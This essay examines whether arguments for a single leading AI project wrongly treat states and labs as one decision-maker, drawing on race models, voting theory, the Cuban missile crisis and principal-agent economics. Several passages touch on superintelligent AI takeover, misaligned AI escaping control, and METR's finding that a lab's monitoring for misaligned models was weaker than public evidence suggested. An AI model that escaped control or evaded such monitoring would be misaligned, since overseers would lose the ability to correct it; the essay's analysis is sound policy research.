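# The unitary-actor assumption in arguments for a single AI leader

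## The case for a single AI leader and its assumption of one decision-maker

The single-leader argument is the claim that the transition to very powerful AI is safer if one state, company or project is well ahead of all others. "Very powerful AI" here usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly whatever human minds can do, or superintelligence, which far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. Supporters use the argument to explain why the United States should stay far ahead of China, and sometimes why competing AI companies should merge.

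The worry behind it is a race. Developers that run neck and neck have a reason to skimp on safety work, because a team that stops to do it may lose its place to a team that doesn't. A developer far ahead can afford to stop. In order, the argument runs:

1. One actor gains a long lead, the lead being the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival.
2. With the rival so far behind, the leader no longer has to match its pace.
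3. The leader spends part of the lead on safety.
4. The leader uses its position to keep others from racing.

Each line describes the leader as if it were a person. A *unitary actor* is a state or organisation that a writer treats as one person, with a single set of aims, beliefs and choices. Historians do this whenever they write that Moscow feared or Washington wanted something. It is often harmless, though the political scientist Graham Allison proposed two rival models. An organisation can also be described in terms of delegation. A *principal* hands over a task and an *agent* carries it out, and the two may want different things and know different things. Examples include a president and a defence agency, a company's board and its chief executive, and a head of research and the engineer who runs the training job. An AI leader consists of many such pairs, and the argument works only if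 together they can decide to slow down and then do it.

### What a lead buys

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) gave a compact version of the argument, including all four steps, in a paper on whether AI developers should publish their work. He imagined a control method that takes six months to design and test, and that developers can start on only once the rest of an AI system is working. In a close race, a team that does this work may lose the lead to a less careful one, and the more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. He also imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A front-runner with enough slack could accept the slower system for a while, and might meanwhile bring about enough global coordination to stop anyone from launching the faster, less desirable kind. His example of such a front-runner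 was "a large coalition".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the same reasoning into a national programme in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. In *The free world must prevail*, he compared a two-month American lead over China with a two-year one. With a two-month lead, the United States would have no margin and would race at full speed through the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research itself. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" part of the lead by delaying for six months at a critical moment, or by devoting a large share of its computing power to alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Once an American win was clear, the United States would offer its adversaries noninterference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits of AI in exchange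 for nonproliferation and safety norms.

A national AI project would do all this, with a government directing the development of very powerful AI through contracts, partnership or ownership. Aschenbrenner forecast such a project by 2027 or 2028 in *The Project*, another essay in the series. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to fund the work, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. Much of his case against leaving the work to private companies concerns authority. He argued that superintelligence would be a weapon, and that a "sane chain of command" for a weapon cannot end in a chief executive or a nonprofit board. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a later report on a possible national project, also has a section on the chain of command.

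Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the US government does not act as a single decision-maker, calling it "infamously dysfunctional." He recalled that after Einstein's 1939 letter to the president about the atomic bomb, officials took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research, and their committee later ignored a British report for months, even though it said a bomb was inevitable. He was not confident that a government AI project would be competent, and he left open how its checks and balances would work. But he described the hard decision of whether to delay training as if one person were making it. In his scenario, the alignment measurements look ambiguous, China may have stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), and the question is whether "we" should "delay the next training run by 3 months." "We" could be the president, the project's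 director, the heads of the merged labs or some committee of them all. They might disagree, partly because they would not all have seen the same measurements.

### Bostrom's singleton

The fourth step, carried far enough, leads to a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, "internal or external", and can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world democracy, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that enough people had adopted and enforced on one another.

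All forms of singleton, a world with one agency at the top, can solve global coordination problems, in which many independent parties each do what suits them and all end up worse off. Bostrom's examples include dangerous arms races, a scramble to burn up the resources of space, extreme inequality after one group gets hold of a decisive technology, and evolutionary pressures toward futures that nobody would want. An AI race is a kind of arms race, and a singleton would have no rivals to race against. Bostrom also acknowledged that a bad singleton would escape the checks that a bad state faces today, when competitors may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and reformers may use better-run neighbours as a model.

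A singleton "need not be monolithic", Bostrom wrote. It could contain a great variety of agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its course. The concept therefore allows for disagreement, but only if the singleton can resolve or contain it, since mastery of internal threats is part of the definition. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his later book, says that a singleton in the sense used there is "internally coordinated" and has no opponents. A singleton is thus unified by definition, but the definition doesn't explain how a group of people who happen to be ahead in AI would become so well coordinated.

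Bostrom took up that gap in *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed confusion, coordination problems and the drawbacks of a takeover among the reasons why a group with a decisive advantage might not form a singleton. Conspirators able to seize power must fear outside infiltration and also "being overthrown by some smaller coalition of insiders". *Superintelligent takeover*, an account of the chapter by Dialogue Review's editor, Ben Walker, illustrates this with a movement whose 60 per cent support is enough to disenfranchise the other 40. A faction within the 60 per cent might then undermine its partners. In Walker's account, a single AI system does not face this risk, because it is one coherent entity. Bostrom, the author most closely associated with the singleton, therefore doubts that human groups will stay united but assumes that an AI system will act as one.

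Bostrom's historical case is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which he thought gave the United States a decisive advantage. John von Neumann and, at times, Bertrand Russell advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union. In 1946 the United States instead proposed the Baruch plan, which would have put its nuclear capacity under an international agency, but the plan failed because the Soviet Union feared being outvoted. Neither idea led to a singleton. The episode is decent evidence that a long lead does not by itself produce the fourth step. It is weaker evidence about the role of unity, because Bostrom attributed American restraint largely to the moral, economic, political and human consequences of a nuclear war, which might also have deterred a single ruler.

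### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the AI race mathematically. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c − s*, so any increase in safety lowers its score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*, where *s* is only the winner's safety level.

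Each team maximises its expected utility. Its utility is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and *1 − e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities. Let *Δ* be the capability gap between the first team and the second, *s* the first team's safety level, and *e* the enmity between teams. If the second team lets the first win, its expected utility is *s(1 − e)*. To win instead, it has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just under *s − Δ*, which is also roughly its expected utility in that case. The second team therefore gains from cutting corners only when *s − Δ* is greater than *s(1 − e)*, or equivalently when *s* is greater than *Δ/e*. So the leader can choose a safety level of *Δ/e* without giving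 the second team a reason to undercut it, or total safety once the gap is as large as the enmity.

For example, with a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity lowers it to 40 per cent, and also widening the gap to 0.5 lowers it to zero.

This fraction expresses the single-leader argument, with the lead (measured here in capability, not months) as the numerator and hostility as the denominator. The number of teams matters because the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is *μ/(n + 1)*, which shrinks as teams are added. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is two in three with two teams and five in six with five. Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

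Each team in the model is a single decision-maker with one capability, one level of enmity and one safety level, which it sets as its best response to the other teams. A merger reduces the number of teams, *n*, from five to four, for example, and the merged team still chooses its safety level, *s*, as a single decision-maker. The model has no variable for whether the two halves still dislike each other, or for whether the people who run the computers keep to the safety level the team's leaders chose. The paper suggests several refinements, including imprecise knowledge of capabilities and unequal enmities, but does not suggest modelling divisions within a team.

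That is reasonable in a model this simple, as long as nobody takes it as a description of reality. *Superintelligence 28*, another of the reading-group guides, includes Miles Brundage's comments on the version in Bostrom's book. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality and useful mainly for probing assumptions. The assumption he probed was that safety trades off against capability, and he suspected the two might sometimes support each other. The assumption of a single decision-maker should be probed in the same way.

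### One actor on one page, several on the next

Two more recent works sometimes treat the leader as a single actor and sometimes as a divided one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, considers what happens if an intelligence explosion is large enough to turn the first AGI project into a de facto world government. At first the note treats the project as a single party. Its governing board has the final say over the AI's behaviour, its technology lets it dominate the world, and if it hands power back to others, that is "the project's choice". When the note discusses how to set up such a project, it treats the project as several parties. In a private company, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or start ignoring it once AGI exists. Control by several governments would be safer, because if one became more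 authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Both discussions are sensible, but the second complicates the first, because if a chief executive can ignore the board, "the project's choice" may be one person's.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against racing to superintelligence, and they are unusually open about the assumption. They write that the case for a race requires states to be "to some extent" rational actors and well informed about what superintelligence would mean. They grant this to show that the case fails even on its own assumptions. In one of their examples, the United States puts the chance that its own superintelligence escapes control at 10 per cent, and the chance that China builds one if America abstains at 20 per cent. On those numbers, a state that cares most about its survival would build superintelligence. The example assigns one pair of probabilities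 to a whole country, but the departments of a real government would probably not agree on either.

They stop assuming that a state is a single decision-maker when they discuss domestic politics. A system that gives a state a decisive advantage over other states would give whoever controls the system (a company, a project leader, a part of the security establishment) the same advantage over the rest of the state. If so, the winner of the race may be one group within a country rather than the country as a whole.

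### The four conditions of unity

To do what the argument describes, a leader needs settled aims, shared information, people who carry out its orders, and aims that persist over time. These conditions can fail separately, and their failures damage different parts of the argument.

Settled aims matter most when the leader decides how to use its lead. In the race model, that choice is a single number. In a real project, defence officials may want to keep the whole lead as a military margin, company executives may want to turn it into products, and safety researchers may want a pause. There may then be no amount of delay that "the leader" prefers. Whichever group has the strongest backing at the time decides how the lead is used, or the lead runs out while they argue.

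The people who can order a pause need to know how far ahead they are. If their intelligence agencies overrate the rival, a long lead will not relieve the pressure to race. They also need to know what the engineers know about the system, or they will see no reason to use the time they have. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, however, ignorance is safer. With two teams and the same parameter values as before, the chance of disaster is one in two if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and two in three if every team knows every team's capability. But a leader cannot deliberately use a lead it doesn't know it has, so the single-leader argument cannot rely on the safety that ignorance provides in the model.

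People also have to carry out the leader's orders. A pause works only if staff actually stop the training runs, and a nonproliferation regime needs inspectors and soldiers who will enforce it. The lead depends on obedience too, since one employee who copies the weights to a rival can wipe it out. Aschenbrenner complained that lab staff, with no vetting, could "go rogue unnoticed". Yet he also counted generals who refuse illegal orders among the safeguards that make a government fit to hold such power. So he wanted the chain of command to hold, but also wanted some people in it to disobey when they had good reason.

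The last condition is persistence. A lead may take years to build, and the bargain with rivals that follows has no natural end date. An election or a new chief executive can bring in people who never agreed to the plan, and rivals can foresee this. In Aschenbrenner's deal, the United States guarantees noninterference just as it gains the power to break that guarantee. MacAskill also wants outsiders to receive "credible reassurances" about their sovereignty. Countries that do not believe such promises may steal model weights, take shortcuts on safety or launch military strikes, all of which MacAskill mentions. In that case the fourth step fails, and the pressure the lead was supposed to relieve returns.

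### How much unity is enough

A defender of the argument can reply that none of these conditions has to hold perfectly, because a single leader only needs to be more unified than several separate rivals would be as a group. No state or company is of one mind, yet many still win wars and keep secrets for decades. Several rivals would each have their own internal disputes and leaks, and they would also compete with each other. The divisions of a single project may dislike each other as much as separate labs do, but they share a budget and a boss. Separate labs that all want to pause must agree on terms and find a way to check that the others have stopped.

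The reply looks strong on rough numbers. If a leader has Aschenbrenner's two-year lead and loses eighteen months of it to infighting, bad information and reversals, six months remain. Aschenbrenner and Bostrom both used a six-month delay as an example, and six months is three times the entire lead in the two-month scenario.

The reply assumes that bringing rivals into one institution removes some of their rivalry rather than just moving it inside, and whether this happens depends on the institution. The reply also works better for slowing down than for controlling others. A leader that only partly slows down still gains some safety. But if a leader gains the power to stop everyone else while it is still unsettled who inside holds that power, Bostrom's smaller coalition of insiders has the most to gain, and no outside competitor is left to correct the result. A fairly disunited leader might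 be good enough for a six-month pause, but lasting control over what the rest of the world builds would require much more unity.

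## Why a group may have no single preference

A group can lack settled aims even when each of its members has them. Suppose three people run an AI project that is far ahead of its rivals. They have to choose between launching a new system (L), delaying it for more safety work (D) and sharing control of it with other countries (S), and they decide by majority vote. They rank the options like this:

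| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security chief | Launch | Delay | Share |
| Head of safety | Delay | Share | Launch |
| Chief diplomat | Share | Launch | Delay |

Each ranking is reasonable. The security chief wants to use the advantage and would rather wait than give any of it away. The head of safety wants more time and thinks foreign partners would at least insist on some care. The diplomat most wants a shared system but thinks that if one country keeps control, waiting only helps its rivals catch up.

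The security chief and the diplomat vote for launching over delaying, the security chief and the head of safety vote for delaying over sharing, and the head of safety and the diplomat vote for sharing over launching. Each option therefore loses to another by majority vote, so whichever one the three choose, two of them would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, discovered such voting cycles in the eighteenth century.

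The chair can exploit the cycle by choosing the order of the votes, because the option held back for the final vote always wins. If the first vote is between L and D, L wins and then loses to S. If it is between D and S, D wins and then loses to L. If it is between S and L, S wins and then loses to D.

The chair can still get any of the three results even if members vote tactically. Suppose the chair holds S back until the final vote. The security chief, who likes S least, can see that L would lose to S. By voting for D in the opening round, the security chief can get D into the final, where it beats S. But a chair who expects this can choose a different order that leads to the result the chair wants.

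If each of the three members picked one of the six possible rankings at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or one in eighteen, would produce a cycle. Cycles should be rarer still among colleagues with a similar outlook. But where a cycle exists, an outsider who hears that "the project wants to delay" learns only about the order of the votes, not what the project's leaders prefer as a group.

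### Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

A better voting method might seem to be the answer. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method solves the problem completely. He considered rules that turn the members' rankings of three or more options into a single ranking for the group, and set out conditions that a reasonable rule should meet:

- The rule works whatever rankings the members hold.
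- The group's ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No member is a dictator, someone whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

No rule meets all of these conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. Points systems avoid cycles, but they let a third option affect the choice between the other two. Suppose the members of a five-person board give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three members rank the options L, D, S and two rank them D, S, L, so D beats L by seven points to six. If those two move S to the bottom, L beats D by eight points to seven, although nobody has changed their mind about L and D. The two who favour D therefore have a reason to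 exaggerate how much they like S. For the three leaders in the cycle, the same points system produces a three-way tie.

A group can get around the theorem if its members' rankings happen to fit a pattern. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority voting works well when rankings are *single-peaked*. This means that the options can be placed along a line so that each member has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. With three options, nobody ranks the middle one last. In the cycle, every option is somebody's last choice, so the rankings aren't single-peaked on any line. But if the diplomat changed one preference, ranking delaying above launching alone (SDL instead of SLD), the options could be placed in the order launch, delay, share, and delay would beat each of the others by two votes to one.

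If the members of a divided team each have an ideal safety level and like other levels less the further they are from it, a majority will settle on the middle member's ideal, and the team will behave much like one person. This gives some support to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which each team chooses a single safety level. The support weakens once the members also have to decide who will control the system, because their preferences on both questions may not fit on a single scale.

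A group can also avoid this problem by accepting a dictator, which in Arrow's sense means a person whose ranking always prevails. That person could be a president or chief executive and need not be a tyrant. The group's ranking is then as coherent as that person's, so the group has settled aims if its head does, though it still needs people who will carry them out.

The three leaders could also require unanimity, which would make each of them a veto player, someone who can block a decision by withholding consent. No proposal to switch from one option to another would pass, so the project would continue with whatever it was already doing, and would launch if it was already preparing to.

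### Agreeing on the reasons but not on the decision

People who want exactly the same thing can still form an incoherent group. Suppose the three leaders agree that early deployment is risky, and that they should deploy only if a rival is close and the model is safe enough. They disagree only about the facts:

| | A rival is close | The model is safe enough | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security chief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
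| Head of safety | Yes | No | No |
| Chief diplomat | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majorities accept both premises, so by the group's own rule it should deploy, yet a majority also thinks that it should not. Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) describe a case in which the defendant is liable if the judges vote on each legal question but not if they vote on the verdict. They credit the philosopher Philip Pettit, who named the problem the *discursive dilemma*, with recognising that it went well beyond courts.

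Under a *premise-based procedure*, the leaders vote on each premise and apply their rule to the results. They deploy, although two of the three think this is a mistake. Under a *conclusion-based procedure*, they vote only on deployment and decide against it, but they cannot give an agreed reason, because a majority rejects each of the two objections. They could also vote first on whether a rival is close (yes) and then on whether to deploy (no). Under their rule, they would then have to conclude that the model is unsafe, which only one of them believes. So whoever chooses the questions can influence both the decision and the group's official view of the facts.

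*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2001) proved that this problem is general. No procedure can accept any consistent set of judgements from each member, treat the members equally, always return complete and consistent group judgements, and decide every proposition in the same way, using only the members' views on that proposition. The premise-based procedure stays consistent by giving up the last requirement, since it ignores what the members think about deployment itself. The result resembles Arrow's but concerns judgements rather than preferences, and *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) compared it with the established results on preferences.

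*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that the impossibility disappears if the members' judgements have a structure that is the counterpart of single-peaked rankings. Roughly, it must be possible to line the members up so that, on every proposition, all those who say yes are on one side and all those who say no are on the other. The three leaders cannot be lined up this way. Dividing them on both premises requires putting the security chief in the middle, but the chief is the only one who says yes to deployment and would have a no on each side.

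In their later book *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argued that a well-organised group can still be an agent in its own right, with beliefs and aims that guide what it does. But counting the members' views on an issue is not enough to find out the group's view on it. The members need some way to notice that their collective judgements clash and to decide which one to give up, for instance by taking a straw vote and reconsidering. On this account, an AI project can have settled aims only if its members have built procedures that produce them. Two projects with the same people but different procedures may act differently.

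### The firm as a coalition

Few organisations vote on what they want. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March, treats a large firm as a coalition of managers, shareholders, workers, suppliers and others, who want different things and know different things. These groups negotiate compromises that become the firm's goals for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. Managers look for results that are good enough on each goal rather than trying to maximise any one of them.

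A firm can leave conflicts between its goals unresolved by attending to the goals one at a time. The sales department solves a sales problem in its own way, and another department later deals with the consequences. A frontier lab could work like this, rushing out a product in the spring and tightening its safety tests after an incident in the summer, without anyone deciding how much safety to give up for a product launch. An observer would be wrong to treat either episode as showing the lab's true preference.

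Cyert and March also introduced *organisational slack*, the resources a firm has beyond what it must pay to keep its coalition together. Slack reduces conflict because the firm can afford both high dividends and generous wages. An AI lead is a kind of slack, measured in months. The single-leader argument assumes that the leader will spend some of it on safety, but every group in a coalition has a claim on it, and the safety staff's claim may not be the strongest.

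*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) applied many of these ideas to governments. One example is John F. Kennedy's first defence budget, which gave the US Air Force about 4 per cent more money but a smaller share of the total. The Air Force protested despite the increase, because its share was what mattered in its rivalry with the other services.

### Three explanations of one blockade

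In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy assembled a group of advisers, the ExCom, and after a week announced a naval blockade. Allison explained the choice of a blockade in three ways, and compared the problem to watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. The moves might come from one player, as most viewers would assume, from several organisations that each move their own pieces by routine, or from several players who bargain over every move.

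The *rational actor* model treats a nation as a single player with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what each option would bring about. In this account of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States considered doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike and a blockade. It chose the blockade as a middle course between inaction and attack. A blockade left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took place in waters the US Navy dominated, and kept stronger measures available.

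In the *organisational process* model, government action is the output of large organisations following their routines, which leaders can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control". Kennedy and most of the ExCom at first liked the idea of a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force, which already had plans for dealing with Castro, proposed an attack of up to 500 sorties. Its planners had classified the missiles as "mobile" and assumed that only extensive bombing would be sure to hit them. A general told Kennedy that a surgical strike could not be guaranteed to be more than 90 per cent effective. In the second week, after Kennedy had chosen the blockade, civilian experts found that moving one of the missiles took six days.

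The *bureaucratic politics* model describes decisions as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs, worries and amounts of influence. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, feared nuclear war and came to favour a blockade as the least dangerous strong response. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, did not want the president to order another Pearl Harbor. While the president was away campaigning, the two men formed a coalition with the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen and used the Air Force's mistaken estimate to raise doubts about a strike. The president noticed who was on each side as well as what they argued. He later told his brother and Sorensen to "pull the group together quickly".

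All three accounts end in the same blockade, so the blockade alone cannot show which is right. They differ more in what they imply would have happened if, for example, the Air Force estimate had been better or the attorney general had been someone else. Historians have also questioned Allison's account. Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book did not explain the crisis and left some of the original conceptual problems unsolved.

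### What a president can overrule

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, Krasner (1972) objected that Allison made the president look far too weak. Presidents choose the heads of the big departments, usually people who share their values. They also influence budgets, decide who gets to speak to them, and can dismiss people who disagree. Robert Kennedy had a role in the Cuban missile crisis because his brother wanted him there, not because his post entitled him to one. When a missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba on 27 October, the ExCom decided to attack a missile base in response, but the president overruled it.

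Stephen Krasner also disputed the idea that officials' jobs determine their opinions. The defence secretary was among the more cautious advisers, and some of the most influential members of the ExCom had no department to defend. Allison had claimed that a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force over who should fly the U-2 delayed the flight that found the missiles by ten days. Krasner attributed only five of those days to the quarrel, and the rest to engine failure and bad weather. He thought the dispute mattered for more than historical accuracy, because voters have nobody to hold responsible for policy if "the machine" makes it.

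This is a good argument that a determined president can supply settled aims. In Arrow's terms, the president is close to a dictator on the questions he cares about, so cycles among his advisers do not matter much. But Krasner conceded that Allison was more convincing about how officials carried out the policy. Kennedy ordered the Navy to move the blockade closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time. Allison inferred from the position of one intercepted ship that the Navy had probably not done so, though he called his reconstruction speculative. The Navy was also forcing Soviet submarines to surface before Kennedy and his advisers knew that it had made contact with Soviet vessels. Kennedy was giving the crisis nearly all his time, yet Krasner concluded that the risks were greater than Kennedy knew. The head of an AI project who ordered a pause would have the same difficulty knowing whether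 the order had been carried out, and probably less time to check.

In *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond asked why a president would bargain with people he can fire. They thought there were two main reasons. Officials may have allies outside the executive branch, especially in Congress, or they may know things that the president does not. Bendor and Hammond found little sign of real bargaining in the ExCom, whose members may have shared a goal and disagreed only about how to reach it. Such a disagreement is closer to the discursive dilemma than to a voting cycle, and better evidence can sometimes resolve it.

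Their main complaint was about the logic of Allison's rational actor model, which considers a single decision at one moment, with little uncertainty and no formal account of how an opponent will respond. It was therefore almost bound to lose the comparison. A better version can explain behaviour that looks confused. Suppose the United States can inspect Cuba closely or casually, and the Soviet Union can install missiles or hold back. If the United States inspects closely, the Soviets will hold back, and the effort of close inspection is wasted. If it inspects casually, the Soviets will want to install missiles, and close inspection becomes worthwhile again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in equilibrium each side chooses partly at random. Unpredictable behaviour therefore doesn't show that a government is divided.

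Bendor and Hammond also thought Allison too pessimistic about organisations, which can do things their members cannot. If five teams work independently on the same part, and each has a 30 per cent chance of finishing on time, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will. They were also surprised that hierarchy played so small a role in a theory of politics inside hierarchies. An organisation's structure works much like a voting agenda, because it determines which proposals people compare and in what order.

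Suppose, for example, that safety and diplomacy belong to one division of the three-person AI project. The division's head chooses between D and S, and then all three leaders vote on that proposal against L. If the diplomat runs the division, the diplomat proposes S, which beats L. If the head of safety runs it and proposes D, L wins. Promoting the head of safety therefore leads to the launch that the head of safety least wanted, unless he or she foresees this and proposes S instead.

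### When treating a group as one actor works

An analyst can accept all of this and still treat a state as one actor. The economist Milton Friedman gave the general defence in 1953, arguing that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. In his example, an observer can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player solves the equations of motion, though the player does not. In international relations, the simplification lets scholars concentrate on how states respond to one another, as Bendor and Hammond point out, and Allison himself called it a "productive shorthand".

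The unitary-actor assumption is defensible when the people inside a group would choose the same thing for their own reasons. In a close AI race, a lab's security chief fears the rival, its sales staff want customers and its researchers want to be first. They may disagree about other things, but they all favour speed, so an outsider who predicts that "the lab" will race will probably be right.

The unitary-actor assumption also holds when one person has the authority to decide and is paying attention. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study in which Kohl tested several models of how presidents and their subordinates make policy. Kohl found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view on it. Even when a leader with authority is paying attention, the assumption works better for predicting what the leader will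 order than what subordinates will do.

A long lead makes both of these circumstances less likely. When a rival is two months behind, everyone in the project has the same reason to hurry, and the head of the project is watching closely. If the lead grows to two years, that shared pressure eases, the head has other things to attend to, and the choice includes what to use the lead for as well as how fast to go. The assumption of a single actor is therefore safer for predicting that a project will race than for predicting that it will stop once it is far enough ahead, as the single-leader argument requires.

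## Why a government cannot fully direct the labs it relies on

Even a president who has settled aims for America's lead in AI and pays close attention to it cannot train a model. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, do that work, so the government has to get at least one of them to do what it wants. The government is the principal and the lab is its agent. Both may want to stay ahead of China, but the government might want a six-month pause while the lab's investors want a product.

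Economists who study delegation would expect three problems. The lab knows more about its models than officials do (*hidden information*). Officials cannot easily see how much effort the lab puts into safety (*hidden action*). Once the state depends on the lab, the lab can demand better terms (*hold-up*).

### What officials know about the labs

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy, interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, including lab researchers, executives and intelligence professionals. One former researcher told them that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs", and that labs try to crack down on technical staff they suspect of talking to it. If so, officials hear mostly from the executives and policy staff a lab chooses to send. The Harrises wanted the leaders of a national project to hear from alignment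 researchers without lab leadership filtering what they say.

A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws at the company. One gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights off the servers undetected. The researcher said managers and security teams knew about both flaws but left them unaddressed for months. An official who did not know about the flaws would have learned little by asking OpenAI whether its weights were safe.

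The state, in turn, doesn't regularly tell the labs what its intelligence agencies know about foreign spying, so the labs cannot judge how much security they need. The Harrises added that China may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does, because China is free to spy on American companies and American agencies are not. A president could therefore believe the US has a two-year lead when a theft has already erased it.

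All this is testimony, mostly anonymous, from before April 2025. The Harrises found many of their contacts through a network of insiders, and discontented employees have more reason to talk. The Harrises also argue for much tighter security, though they acknowledge that most labs had improved somewhat. The interviews are good evidence that some staff thought officials were badly informed, but weaker evidence of how badly informed officials were.

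Full access would not give officials a single answer either, because a lab's researchers may disagree with one another. The Harrises asked 12 current and former researchers how likely people were to lose control of superintelligent AI. Typical answers ranged from 10 to 80 per cent, and having a financial interest in a lab made no noticeable difference.

A better test is to compare what a lab publishes with what it holds back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI systems was low, partly because safeguards would probably limit the harm from misbehaviour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read a fuller internal version.

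In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

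The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples did not overturn the verdict of low risk, but they changed the reasons for believing it. Those reasons matter to a government deciding when to slow down, because good monitoring may also keep the risk low for the next model, whereas any protection that comes from limited capability shrinks as models improve. An official who read only the public version could correctly believe that the models of July 2026 were low risk but wrongly expect the same of their successors.

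The review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on a document Anthropic wrote, so it could not reveal anything the company had left out of both versions. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"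 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A state that plans to use its lead at the critical moment would want to know about such a crossing when it happens, not months later.

A contract can't make a lab report a fault that the lab hasn't found. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights the company's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter, that bore on chemical and biological risks and that the company had previously failed to notice.

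### Paying for what officials can measure

Even a well-informed government has to give the lab a reason to be careful. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 why this is difficult when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on whatever the tests don't measure.

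Here is a toy case with invented numbers. A lab has 10 units of effort to split between capability, *a*, and safety, *s*. The government can check capability milestones, such as a benchmark score or a delivery date, so it pays the lab *w* for each unit of *a*. It cannot observe *s* and pays nothing for it. The lab still gets some benefit from safety, because accidents embarrass it and upset customers. This benefit is 8√*s*, so the first units of safety effort help more than later ones. The lab's total gain is:

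*w* × *a* + 8√*s*, where *a* = 10 − *s*

One more unit of safety effort costs the lab *w* in lost milestone payments and brings in 4/√*s*. The lab adds safety effort until the two are equal, at *s* = 16/*w*². Suppose the government values the work at 3*a* + 12√*s*.

| Milestone payment (*w*) | Safety effort (*s*) | Capability effort (*a*) | Total payment | Value to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
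| 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 42 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 36 | 39 |

Doubling the milestone payment cuts safety effort from 4 units to 1. The government pays three times as much and gets less of what it wants. The lab has not broken its contract or lied to anyone, and an official who looked only at the milestones would think the new contract was a success.

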